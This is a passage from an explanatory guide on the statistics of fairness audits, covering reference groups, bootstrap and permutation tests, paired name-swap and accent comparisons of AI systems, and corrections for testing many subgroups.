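| Historically advantaged group (white) | −4.4 | Does the system add to an existing inequality? | Differences among the other groups |
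| Everyone else | about −7 | Do members of this group get worse results than non-members? | A mixture of good and bad results among non-members |
| Overall average | −5.0 | How far is this group from the average result? | The gap for any group large enough to dominate the average |
| Fixed standard (90%) | −3.1 | Is the system good enough for this group? | Inequality between groups that all pass |

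The value of a fixed standard is hard to justify, but it has no sampling error, so the auditor needs only the group's own interval. For Black subjects, this interval is about 83% to 90.4%, which narrowly includes the standard.

With any other reference, sampling error in the reference affects every gap in the audit. If the reference group's estimated rate is two points too high by chance, every other group looks two points worse. *A note on the choice of reference category*, a teaching document, suggests using the largest category for its stability and warns against ever using a very small one.

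### The best-performing group

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes a common method of judging other languages or accents by the criteria used for the highest-performing one. American hiring audits similarly compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. But if the auditor picks the best group from the same data used to estimate the gap, that group's measured performance is probably better than its true performance.

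Suppose ten groups of 200 people all have a true error rate of 10%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. On average, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 6.7% and the highest about 13.3%, a gap of 6.5 points even though the true rates are equal. On average, the other nine groups will look 3.6 points worse than the best one.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the best-minus-worst difference and the best-to-worst ratio. The bias grew when they divided the same number of people into more groups. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if its true performance varied as much between age bands as between languages.

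Bootstrapping makes this worse because resampling adds a second round of chance differences to those already in the sample's rates. Lum and her co-authors simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and bootstrapped the variance between groups. None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value, zero. They correct for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and roughly twice that amount in each resample. Coverage then rose to over 99% for identical groups and to 93%–95% for groups that really differed. In census data, the uncorrected intervals showed a clear difference between racial groups in a model's true positive rate, but the corrected interval included zero.

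The correction estimates only the overall spread. To estimate how far a particular group is behind the best group, an auditor can pick the best group using an earlier audit or half of the current data, then measure the gaps on data not used to pick it.

### The average and everyone else

A group compared with the overall average is partly compared with itself. Let p be the group's share of the data, m its rate and r the rate among everyone else. The overall rate is pm + (1 − p)r, so

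m − overall rate = (1 − p)(m − r)

The overall average includes the group being compared with it, so a group that makes up 72% of the data will differ from the average by only 28% of its gap from everyone else. Freese and Johfre (2022) illustrate this in *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* with an American survey in which people rated their own social standing out of ten. Latino respondents were 0.33 points below the average and white respondents 0.08 above it, which makes the Latino gap look four times as large. Compared with everyone else, Latino respondents were 0.38 below and white respondents 0.25 above. Both comparisons give the same p-values, because using the average shrinks the gap and its standard error by the same factor.

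*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared each subgroup of hospital patients with the whole test set. In the test of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, 72% of patients were white. The model's area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks patients who die above those who survive, was 0.61 overall, 0.62 for white patients and 0.45 for Black patients. The score for white patients was bound to be close to the overall score because they made up most of the test set.

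*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) avoids this by comparing each subgroup with all remaining patients, but the comparison group then changes each time. As a result, subtracting one subgroup's gap from another's doesn't give the gap between them, although it would if both gaps were measured from the average.

### Dominant groups as the default

Many researchers use white people or men as the reference group without explaining why. In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) examined several years of tables in two leading social science journals. White people were included in the reference group in 92% of tables with a race variable, and men were the reference group in 76% of tables with a gender variable. Researchers didn't state the reference group in half of the race tables and 79% of the gender tables.

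One of their objections is that this habit presents dominant groups as normal and everyone else as a deviation. They cite an experiment in which reading that girls are as good as boys at maths strengthened the stereotype that boys are better. The experiment tested sentences, so applying its result to statistical tables is an extrapolation.

Their other objection is practical and harder to dismiss. A table that shows only each group's gap from white people leaves out the precision of comparisons between the other groups. In the police test, the standard errors of the gaps from white subjects are 1.2 points for Asian subjects and 2.1 for Black subjects. A reader could work out that the Asian–Black gap is 11 points, but combining those two standard errors in the usual way would give 2.4 points instead of the correct 1.9, because both gaps contain the same error in the white rate, which cancels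 out in the subtraction. Publishing every group's rate and standard error lets readers calculate the standard error of any gap.

An advantaged group can still be a good reference when the auditor wants to know whether a system adds to a known disadvantage. The auditor can name the group before seeing any results, which avoids the bias of picking the best performer, and later audits can use the same group. Johfre and Freese accept a dominant group as the reference where theory supports it, such as native-born people in a study of immigrants' experience. They are more doubtful about using men as the baseline for a pay gap, because the gap may reflect men's advantages as much as women's disadvantages.

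When no group is a natural choice of reference, they suggest choosing the one that makes the displayed differences positive. For error rates, that is the group with the lowest rate, so an auditor who follows this advice gets the exaggerated gaps that Lum and colleagues describe.

### Reference groups in adjusted comparisons

Swapping the reference group changes only the sign of a simple gap between two groups. But when the auditor asks how much of the gap other characteristics explain, swapping it can also change the size of the explained part. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method for answering this question, fits a regression to each group. It then uses one group's regression to estimate how much of the gap comes from differences in characteristics, such as blood pressure on admission, and treats the rest as unexplained.

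Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, applied it to intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. Men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference, men's condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference, it accounted for −0.7 points, as if men had arrived in slightly better condition. Only the 2.1-point estimate differed significantly from zero.

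The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the data. Switching the reference reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tabular data. Reversals were significant at the 5% level in only 2 of those 27 subsets and 19 of those 76, so most could have been noise. The researchers recommend always reporting the results with both references.

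### Differences and ratios

A gap can be a difference or a ratio, and when errors are rare, one can grow while the other shrinks. The table shows false positive rates from the police test at five thresholds.

| Threshold | White subjects | Black subjects | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 39.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 21.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 | about 140 |
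| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 | undefined |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | undefined |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference by 34 points, which makes the software look much fairer, but it also multiplies the ratio by about 30, which makes the software look much less fair.

The ratio of 140 is too unstable to quote as a finding. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, as it would if one person had caused every false positive. Without that person the ratio would be infinite, and with a second such person it would be about 70. The difference in rates would barely change in either case, and its interval is roughly 2.6 to 8.4 points. The ratio of 100 for Asian subjects, whose rate was 4.0%, is unstable for the same reason.

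Ratios are more useful when both groups have enough errors. The auditor computes the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√((SE_A/rate_A)² + (SE_B/rate_B)²)

and then converts the limits back. At the 0.80 threshold, women's false positive rate was 2.5 times men's, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.6. A ratio can reveal a disparity that looks trivial as a difference, such as error rates of 0.1% and 0.01% in a system that handles millions of cases. However, it depends on whether the auditor counts errors or successes. At 0.80, the software correctly returned no match for 94.5% of Black subjects' searches and 99.96% of white subjects', a ratio of 0.95. The difference is still 5.5 points. Reporting both measures next to the two rates avoids most of these problems.

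The threshold matters just as much. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the software finds a true match, if there is one, in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, and the Black–white difference at those thresholds ranged from 5.5 to 39 points. The people at risk are those in the database whom the software wrongly returns, and they mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person searched for. The Home Office says that trained staff check every potential match and that it has bought a replacement algorithm. The tested version was also old, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the vendor as saying that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

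### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if group labels were unrelated to the results. In the earlier example of 24 errors against 18 in groups of 200, the auditor pools all 400 people, shuffles the labels, assigns 200 people to each group and recomputes the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap of at least three points in either direction, which is about 0.42 in this example. The standard error formula gave 0.33. The permutation p-value is higher because shuffled gaps are always whole numbers of points, and the test counts every gap of exactly three points.

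Shuffling assumes that the groups are alike in every respect, but the auditor usually wants to test only whether one metric is equal. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) simulated a classifier with a false negative rate of 10% in each of two groups of 200 people. Actual positives made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the two rates had denominators of about 160 and 40. After shuffling, both denominators are about 100. The observed gap has a standard error of 5.3 points, but the shuffled gaps have a standard error of only 4.2. Shuffling therefore understates the sampling error, and the test raised a false alarm 12.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

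The proposed solution is to studentize the gap, dividing it by its standard error in the real data and in every shuffle. This lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%. For a false negative rate, the auditor can also shuffle group labels only among the true positives, which keeps the denominators at 160 and 40.

The error can be far larger. FairTest, an open-source auditing tool, used an unstudentized test of the correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated an attribute resembling age that was uncorrelated with the errors but affected how widely they varied. FairTest's test falsely detected a correlation in 75% of simulations, while the studentized version did so in 4%.

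If each person supplies many rows, Wang advises keeping each person's rows together when shuffling, as in the bootstrap. If the groups also differ in something else that affects the outcome, such as when their cases arrived, she suggests shuffling only within each time window.

### P-values from a bootstrap

There are two common ways to get a p-value from bootstrap resamples. The simpler one is to take the share of resampled gaps that are zero or have the opposite sign from the observed gap, and double it. In the example of 24 and 18 errors, about 18% of the resampled gaps are zero or negative, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. The p-value is below 0.05 roughly when the 95% percentile interval excludes zero, so this method has the same faults as that interval in small samples.

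Roller and colleagues used a one-sided version for the intensive-care model. Their p-value was the share of 1,000 resamples in which the supposedly better-served group did no better, without doubling. By this test the model performed significantly better for white patients than for Black patients, but only 24 Black patients in the test set died. The result is fragile because the published intervals for the two groups imply a two-sided p-value of about 0.1, and a one-sided test is appropriate only if the auditor chose the direction before seeing the data. The score also tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and the death rate was 9% for Black patients and 11% for white patients.

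The alternative is to resample under the hypothesis of no gap. The auditor subtracts the observed gap from every resampled gap, which centres them on zero, and calculates the proportion that are at least as far from zero as the observed gap. With 24 and 18 errors this also gives about 0.37, because the resampled gaps are nearly symmetrical. The two methods can disagree when the data are skewed.

Centring the gaps on zero does not make the test reliable in small groups. In the simulation with 160 and 40 true positives, DiCiccio and colleagues found that the test raised a false alarm 10.8% of the time. If the classifier misses only one of the 40, resamples of that group vary very little, and a gap that arose by chance looks statistically significant. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the studentized permutation test instead. That test produces only a p-value, so Wang advises also reporting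 the gap and its interval.

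## Paired comparisons and when they are valid

When an auditor sends a chatbot the same prompt twice and changes only the name in it, a chatbot that refuses under one name will usually refuse under the other. A paired analysis uses this correlation and can cut the standard error of the gap by more than half. But a paired test gives a meaningless p-value if the answers it pairs are not related.

### What counts as a pair

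A comparison is paired when each observation in one condition has one matching observation in the other, and the auditor can name what links them before seeing any results. The link might be a prompt sent with two names, a script recorded in two accents, or a patient whom two models both assess. The auditor then analyses one difference per pair. The variance of that difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

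The covariance is positive when pairs with a high result in one condition tend to have a high result in the other. If the paired cases are unrelated, the covariance is zero and Var(A − B) is the sum of the two variances, as it is for separate groups. The standard error of the gap is the square root of Var(A − B)/n, where n is the number of pairs.

If the two conditions have equal variances and the correlation within pairs is ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 the standard error falls by 55%, but at ρ = 0.1 it falls by only 5%.

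### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, each once with name A and once with name B, and counts refusals.

| | Refused with B | Answered with B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with A | 200 | 40 |
| Answered with A | 20 | 740 |

The chatbot refuses 24% of prompts with name A and 22% with name B, a gap of two points. If the auditor ignores the pairing and treats these as 2,000 separate prompts, the standard error is 1.9 points, the interval is −1.7 to 5.7 points, and the p-value is 0.29.

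With the pairs intact, only the 60 prompts with different results matter to the test. McNemar's test rests on a simple argument: if the name made no difference, each of those 60 would be as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. With b prompts refused only for A and c refused only for B, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 20²/60 = 6.67

which gives a p-value of 0.01. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.013, and is the better choice when there are few such prompts. The standard error of the gap is

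√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 0.77 points

so the paired interval is 0.5 to 3.5 points. To get the same precision from unrelated prompts, the auditor would need about 5,900 for each name.

McNemar's test doesn't use the 940 prompts with matching results, but they still affect the size of the gap. If the same 40 and 20 mismatches had occurred among 100,000 prompts, the p-value would still be 0.01, but the gap would be 0.02 percentage points, which few people would act on.

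Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt with the same name may be refused on one run and answered on the next. These flips go in both directions equally often, so they widen the interval but don't invalidate McNemar's test. Sending every prompt twice with name A shows how many mismatches occur when the name doesn't change. An auditor who can run each version several times should average each version's results for each prompt and analyse the 1,000 differences between those averages.

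### The paired bootstrap

To bootstrap these data, the auditor draws 1,000 prompts with replacement and keeps both answers to each prompt drawn. One resample might contain 43 prompts refused only for A and 17 refused only for B, a gap of 2.6 points, and another might contain 35 and 24, a gap of 1.1 points. Over many resamples, the middle 95% of gaps run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which matches the interval from the formula.

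Resampling A's answers and B's answers separately is a mistake because it breaks the pairs and produces the interval of −1.7 to 5.7 points again. Keeping the pairs together doesn't account for similarity between prompts, however. If the 1,000 prompts came from ten templates, the auditor still has to resample whole templates.

A permutation test should also preserve the pairing. Wang's statistics primer recommends shuffling labels only within matched pairs, which here means tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two names. Swapping changes nothing when both names get the same result, so this test is equivalent to the exact version of McNemar's test.

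### Groups that have no pairs

Two separate groups of people do not form pairs, even when they are the same size. In the audit with 24 errors among 200 people in one group and 18 among 200 in the other, a spreadsheet might list the groups in adjacent columns. Statistical software will run McNemar's test on those rows, but the result depends on how each column is ordered. If both columns are sorted so that the errors come first, 18 rows contain two errors and six contain an error only in the first group, which gives an exact p-value of 0.03. If the same errors are arranged so that no row contains two, 24 rows contain an error only in the first group and 18 only in the second, which gives a p-value of 0.44.

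When an audit calls its comparison paired, as a published audit of Medicaid patients does, a reader should look for what links the two members of each pair.

Some comparisons are paired in one respect and unpaired in another. Suppose a hospital runs its old model and an updated one on the same 400 men and 400 women. For men, the update corrects 20 errors and introduces 8, so their error rate falls by three points (p = 0.02). For women, it corrects 12 and introduces 12, so their error rate doesn't change. The two models are paired within each sex, but the men and women are separate groups, so the auditor has to combine the two standard errors, 1.3 and 1.2 points, to compare the changes. Men gained three points relative to women, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5, so the auditor cannot conclude that the update favours men.

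### Emergency triage with one word changed

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used paired comparisons to study how teams of language models prioritise emergency patients. They turned 120 real hospital cases into short vignettes and wrote each in five versions, four with a racial descriptor and one without. "A 47-year-old male presents" became "A 47-year-old Black male presents", and nothing else changed. The models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent).

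Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies answered independently, then read some of the other copies' answers over two rounds and revised their own. A final call to the model combined the answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models in four arrangements: every member read all the others, each read two neighbours in a ring, each read only the member before it in a chain, or one member acted as a hub. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times, which gave 360 pairs of Black and white versions per combination.

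In all 20 combinations, the teams gave the Black version more urgent triage on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. In 18 of them, the two versions received the same level in at least 90% of pairs.

An audit of accuracy would probably have missed this. On the 60 cases with a reference triage level, each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and white versions. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. When the researchers had two of the models give reasons for their answers, 62 of 720 pairs received different decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

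Wang and colleagues describe their figures as descriptive point estimates and base their claims on the direction of the gaps and its consistency across models. They report no p-values, but they publish how many pairs differed in each direction, which is all that McNemar's test requires. However, the 360 pairs come from only 120 cases, each run three times, so the pairs may not be independent. If the word "Black" changes the result for a borderline case in one run, it may well do so in the other two.

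An auditor with the case-level results could average each case's three differences and resample the 120 cases. The published counts are only enough to calculate limits for the test statistic, using two extreme assumptions. If the three runs are independent, the ordinary formula applies. If each case gives the same result in all three runs, the statistic should be a third of what that formula gives. The table shows both limits for five of the 20 combinations.

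| Model and arrangement | More urgent for Black version | More urgent for white version | Gap, in levels | p if runs are independent | p if runs always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chain | 22 | 0 | 0.061 | under 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| Mistral, all read all | 35 | 10 | 0.069 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3, all read all | 23 | 6 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4, all read all | 13 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
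| Mistral, ring | 20 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Of the 20 combinations, 16 have p-values below 0.05 under the first assumption and 9 under the second. The evidence that the label shifts triage is therefore fairly strong for some combinations, especially Llama's, and weak for others.

The agreement between the 20 combinations is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them used the same 120 cases. A few unusually borderline patients could shift every combination's results in the same direction. The three runs don't measure that risk, because they show how much the answers vary on these patients, not how much they would vary on others. It is still meaningful that five separately developed models show a gap in the same direction. But the size of the gap at another hospital is uncertain, and there are too few data to rank the arrangements.

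A paired comparison isolates the effect of a label only if neither answer influences the other, and one test in the same study did not meet this condition. As a remedy for the gap between team decisions, the researchers gave each of the five team members a different version of the same patient. The team then made one decision for all the versions, which left no pair of decisions to compare, so the researchers measured the gap between the member who saw the Black version and the member who saw the white one after both rounds of discussion. Where every member read all the others, this gap was 67% to 94% smaller than the original gap between team decisions. However, people or models that read each other's answers tend to converge whatever caused their disagreement, so the smaller gap may not mean that the label had less effect.

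### The same words in another voice

Auditors can easily swap names in text, but few speakers have two native accents, so auditors of speech systems have to decide what to hold constant. The cleanest design holds the voice constant. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) combines identical audio with different faces and compares the transcription errors, so a consistent difference must come from the image.

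*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used voice cloning to produce the same wording in six accents, and collected 2,880 interactions with three speech models. Another language model judged the replies. For LFM2-Audio, average helpfulness was 0.59 points higher for Southern British, the best-scoring accent, than for Eastern European, the worst. For Qwen3-Omni, the spread between accents was only 0.14 points. In head-to-head comparisons, replies to Eastern European speech also lost to replies to every other accent.

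A second analysis, in which the judge picked the best and worst replies in each of 238 groups, found much smaller differences between accents. Each accent's estimated chance of ranking first was between 15.1% and 18.4%, compared with 16.7% if all six were treated equally. No accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, but with so few groups, the analysis could have missed modest differences. For respectfulness, 88% of the head-to-head comparisons were ties. Ties, like prompts refused under both names, don't show which group did better, so only about 120 of every 1,000 such comparisons would be informative.

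If voice-cloning software renders one accent less naturally than another, the audit measures the effects of the accent and the poor rendering together. *VIBE* (2026) avoids this by using recordings of real people. In its main dataset, everyone reads the same paragraph, so the wording is matched, but the speakers still differ in pitch, pace and microphone as well as accent. The speaker is therefore the unit to resample in the bootstrap.

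The study repeated its accent tests on a second collection, in which 24 speakers read a wider range of sentences. Most of the larger disparities remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The models ranked in a similar order of bias on both collections (rank correlation 0.76), which supports the ranking. Claims about any particular accent are less certain, because the 24 speakers had several first languages, with only a few people for each.

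An unpaired test is right when the groups contain different speakers who are not matched. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) averages the errors for each speaker, then compares groups with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap in averages by its standard error without assuming that the groups have equal variance. For ZIPA, a model that transcribes speech sounds, the error rate was 9.2 points higher for speakers aged 19 or under than for those in their twenties.

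### What a null result leaves open

A paired audit estimates the effect of what the auditor changed. In the triage study that was one word, and in a name audit it is whatever the model associates with the name, which may include class or age as well as race. Real users also ask about different problems, write in different dialects, and give more or less background, so a chatbot could treat every name identically and still serve one group badly.

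Paired comparisons of transcripts can miss large gaps in speech recognition accuracy. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the leading transcription programs get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers', and companies and schools use such programs to assess job interviews and reading tests. An auditor who swapped names in the interview transcripts might find no gap, because both versions would contain the same transcription errors.

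The same caution applies to controlled speech tests. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) varied the language, accent and speaker gender of spoken questions and the order of the answer options, and found audio models relatively robust to demographic factors. This is good evidence about multiple-choice questions read aloud under controlled conditions, but weaker evidence about how the models would handle a distressed caller on a poor phone line.

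Comparing real users instead can show a gap even when the system ignores group membership. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of questions about drug doses and 10% of all others, whoever asks. If half of group A's questions are about doses and only a fifth of group B's are, the refusal rates are 25% and 16%. An observational audit correctly finds a nine-point gap, and a paired audit correctly finds none. The nine points come from case mix, the different kinds of request each group makes, and are no evidence that the chatbot reacts to group membership.

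If the chatbot is right to refuse, group A has little reason to complain. But if many of the people it refuses are carers with ordinary questions about a relative's medicine, the system serves them worse, and a paired test that changes names won't detect it. To learn how a system performs in use, an auditor needs data from that use, even if a paired test finds no difference.

### Matching

Matching is a compromise between the two designs. The auditor keeps real cases but compares each one from group A with a similar one from group B, in these steps:

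1. Choose the characteristics that make two cases comparable, such as topic, age or severity, without looking at the system's outputs.
2. For each case in group A, find a case in group B with the same or nearly the same values.
3. Set aside the cases that have no acceptable match.
4. Check that the matched groups really are alike on the chosen characteristics.
5. Compare the outputs with paired methods, keeping matched cases together in any resampling.

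When auditors match on many characteristics, exact matches become scarce, so they often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a case with those characteristics belongs to group A.

Suppose each group in the chatbot example asked 1,000 questions. Group A has 500 about doses and group B has 200, so matching on topic yields 200 pairs of dose questions and 500 pairs of other questions. The expected refusal rate among these pairs is 18.6% in both groups, so there is no gap. But 300 of group A's dose questions, the kind the chatbot refuses most often, have no match and are excluded. The result therefore describes only the requests that the groups have in common. The auditor could keep all of group A by using some of group B's dose questions more than once, but the result would then depend heavily on those 200 questions.

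Matching also improves precision much less than true pairing does. Two people who ask about doses may word their questions quite differently, so the correlation within pairs in this example is only about 0.12, and the standard error falls by 6%, compared with 59% in the name-swap example.

Choosing what to match on is harder. The groups can still differ in characteristics that nobody recorded, and a recorded characteristic may reflect unequal treatment. If nurses tend to record Black patients' pain as milder than it is, matching on recorded pain can pair a Black patient in severe pain with a white patient in moderate pain, and giving them the same triage priority then looks fair.

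Regression adjusts for such characteristics without discarding cases, but it depends on the model fitting the data and leaves the same factors unaccounted for. Wang gives an invented example in which a chatbot's replies to one group score 1.5 points harsher on a ten-point scale. That group's prompts are also more difficult, and the gap is 0.6 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.1, when difficulty is held fixed. She advises reporting both gaps and explaining what each means, since the group experiences the full 1.5-point gap.

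## Testing many subgroups at once

An auditor who compares ten groups with a reference on four metrics at five decision thresholds makes 200 comparisons. If the system treats every group alike and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about ten of the 200 will look significant. Intersectional subgroups quickly increase the number of comparisons. Two sexes, six racial categories and three age bands make 11 groups when the auditor takes one attribute at a time, and 83 when the auditor also includes every combination of two or three attributes, such as women under 25.

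If there are no true gaps, m independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95^m chance of producing at least one false positive. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, calculate this chance as 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. Tests in a real audit usually overlap, because a 23-year-old woman counts as a woman, as a person under 25 and as a woman under 25. False positives then tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but the expected number is still 5% of the tests.

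Corrections for multiple testing control one of two error rates. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the share of false positives among the gaps an auditor declares, averaged over many repetitions of the audit. If an auditor declares 20 gaps and two are false, the share for that audit is 10%. When some of the gaps are real, keeping the familywise rate at 5% is much stricter than keeping the false discovery rate at 5%, because even one false positive alongside 20 correct findings counts as a failure.

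### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose an audit compares ten separate groups with a fixed standard and gets the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Seven are under 0.05.

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
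| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Gaps declared | 7 without correction | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, so only the first gap remains significant. The correction keeps the familywise rate at or below 5% in any audit, because the chance that at least one of ten events happens can never exceed the sum of their probabilities, however they are related. Gelman and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that it implicitly assumes independent tests. Overlap between groups only makes the correction stricter than necessary.

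Holm's method starts by comparing the smallest p-value with the same limit, 0.05/10. If it passes, the auditor declares that gap and compares the next smallest p-value with 0.05/9, then the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Here the fourth p-value fails. The limits can loosen because each correctly declared gap leaves one fewer chance of a false positive. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never declares fewer gaps, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for plain tests.

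The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Its limit at rank k is k/10 × 0.05. The auditor finds the lowest row in which the p-value is within its limit, here the sixth, and declares that gap and all those above it. This includes the fifth gap, even though it misses its own limit. The sixth limit is 0.03. If none of the ten groups had a true gap, about 0.3 of them would fall below 0.03 by chance, and 0.3 is 5% of the six gaps declared. The guarantee covers the list as a whole, so it would not apply if a newspaper quoted only the weakest of the six gaps. Wang notes that the procedure is most reliable when tests are independent or positively dependent, and uses a target of 10% as an example. At 10%, the seventh gap would also qualify.

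The methods can give different results on real data too. Gelman and colleagues analysed an American programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with Benjamini–Hochberg and at five with Bonferroni.

Confidence intervals need the same correction. To give ten intervals a 95% chance of all containing their true values, the Bonferroni method widens each from 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate to 2.81. For 40 intervals, each extends 3.23 standard errors either side, which is 65% wider than without the correction.

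### Several groups against one reference

When every group is compared with the same reference group, chance error in the reference group's estimate shifts all the gaps in the same direction, so several may appear significant at once. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this correlation. Dunnett's test (1955) uses it to set a slightly lower critical value.

Suppose nine groups and the reference group all have the same standard error. Any two of the nine gaps then have a correlation of 0.5. To find the right limit, a statistician can simulate all ten groups with equal true rates, divide each group's gap from the reference by that gap's standard error, and record the largest absolute value. This value is below 2.69 in 95% of simulations, so a gap has to exceed 2.69 standard errors to be statistically significant. Bonferroni's limit for nine tests is 2.77.

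That reduction is small, but it grows when the reference group is small compared with the others, because more of the error in each gap then comes from the reference. The test is valid only if the auditor named the reference beforehand. If the reference is whichever group happened to do best, the gaps are biased upwards, and Dunnett's limit doesn't correct for that bias.

### Bounds that hold for every group

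Keeping the largest deviation also works when groups overlap in complicated ways and no table gives the limit. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do it with the bootstrap. Their gap is a group's average on some metric minus a target, such as the average for everyone. If the metric is accuracy, an auditor who wants to show that no group does too badly needs a lower limit on each gap. The simplest version goes like this:

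1. Compute every group's gap in the audit trail.
2. Draw the same number of cases from the audit trail with replacement, and compute every group's gap again.
3. For each group, subtract the original gap from the resampled one.
4. Keep the largest of these deviations and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and find the 95th percentile of the largest deviations. Call it t.
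6. Subtract t from every group's original gap.

If the group with the largest deviation stays within t, all the others do too, so the limits set with t all hold at once. Each resample contains whole cases with all their attributes, which automatically preserves the overlap between groups.

This version works poorly when some groups are small. In a group of eight people, one more error changes the error rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the largest deviation in nearly every resample comes from a very small group. The bootstrap estimates those deviations poorly, and a group of 3,000 people gets a wide margin that only a group of eight needs.

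Cherian and Candès first multiply each deviation by the square of the group's share of the data (strictly, its share in the sample times its share in the resample). This keeps tiny groups from dominating the maximum and makes the bootstrap reliable. But to get a limit for each group, the auditor then has to divide t by the squared share, which makes the margins for small groups very wide. A group that makes up 1% of the data gets a margin 2,500 times as wide as one that makes up 50%, whereas ordinary standard errors would differ by a factor of about seven.

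The second repair fixes the widths. The auditor also divides each deviation by a scaling factor s before taking the maximum, which changes the limit to

lower limit = gap − t × s/share²

where s is roughly share^(3/2) times the standard deviation of the metric. The powers of the share then cancel to 1/√share, so the margin narrows with the square root of the group's size, as a normal standard error does. Below a floor, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the data, s stops shrinking. A group with a 0.5% share therefore gets a margin four times as wide as a group at the floor, instead of 1.4 times. They also recommend relying mostly on the standard deviation for everyone rather than on each group's own, since estimating it separately for small groups can make the limits less trustworthy.

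The guarantee is exact only in large samples. Cherian and Candès ran simulations with a nominal level of 90%, using overlapping ranges of an input variable as the groups. They counted how often every limit in the set was correct.

| Cases in the audit trail | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, first repair only | 84% | 83% | 86% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Linear model, both repairs | 84% | 81% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 88% |
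| Prediction intervals, both repairs | 81.5% | 87% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 91% |

They understate the shortfall in small samples by calling it minimal. Coverage of 81% means a failure rate of 19%, almost twice the intended 10%. Each figure comes from 200 trials and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results for 1,600 cases are compatible with 90% coverage, but the 81% result is not. An auditor with a few hundred cases should assume that a "90%" set of limits has coverage nearer to 85%.

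The second repair is still useful. With 1,600 cases, the limits for the linear model confirmed 74% of the ranges that truly met a given standard with both repairs, compared with 38% with the first repair alone. With 100 cases, the figures were 15% and 4%.

### Certifying and flagging

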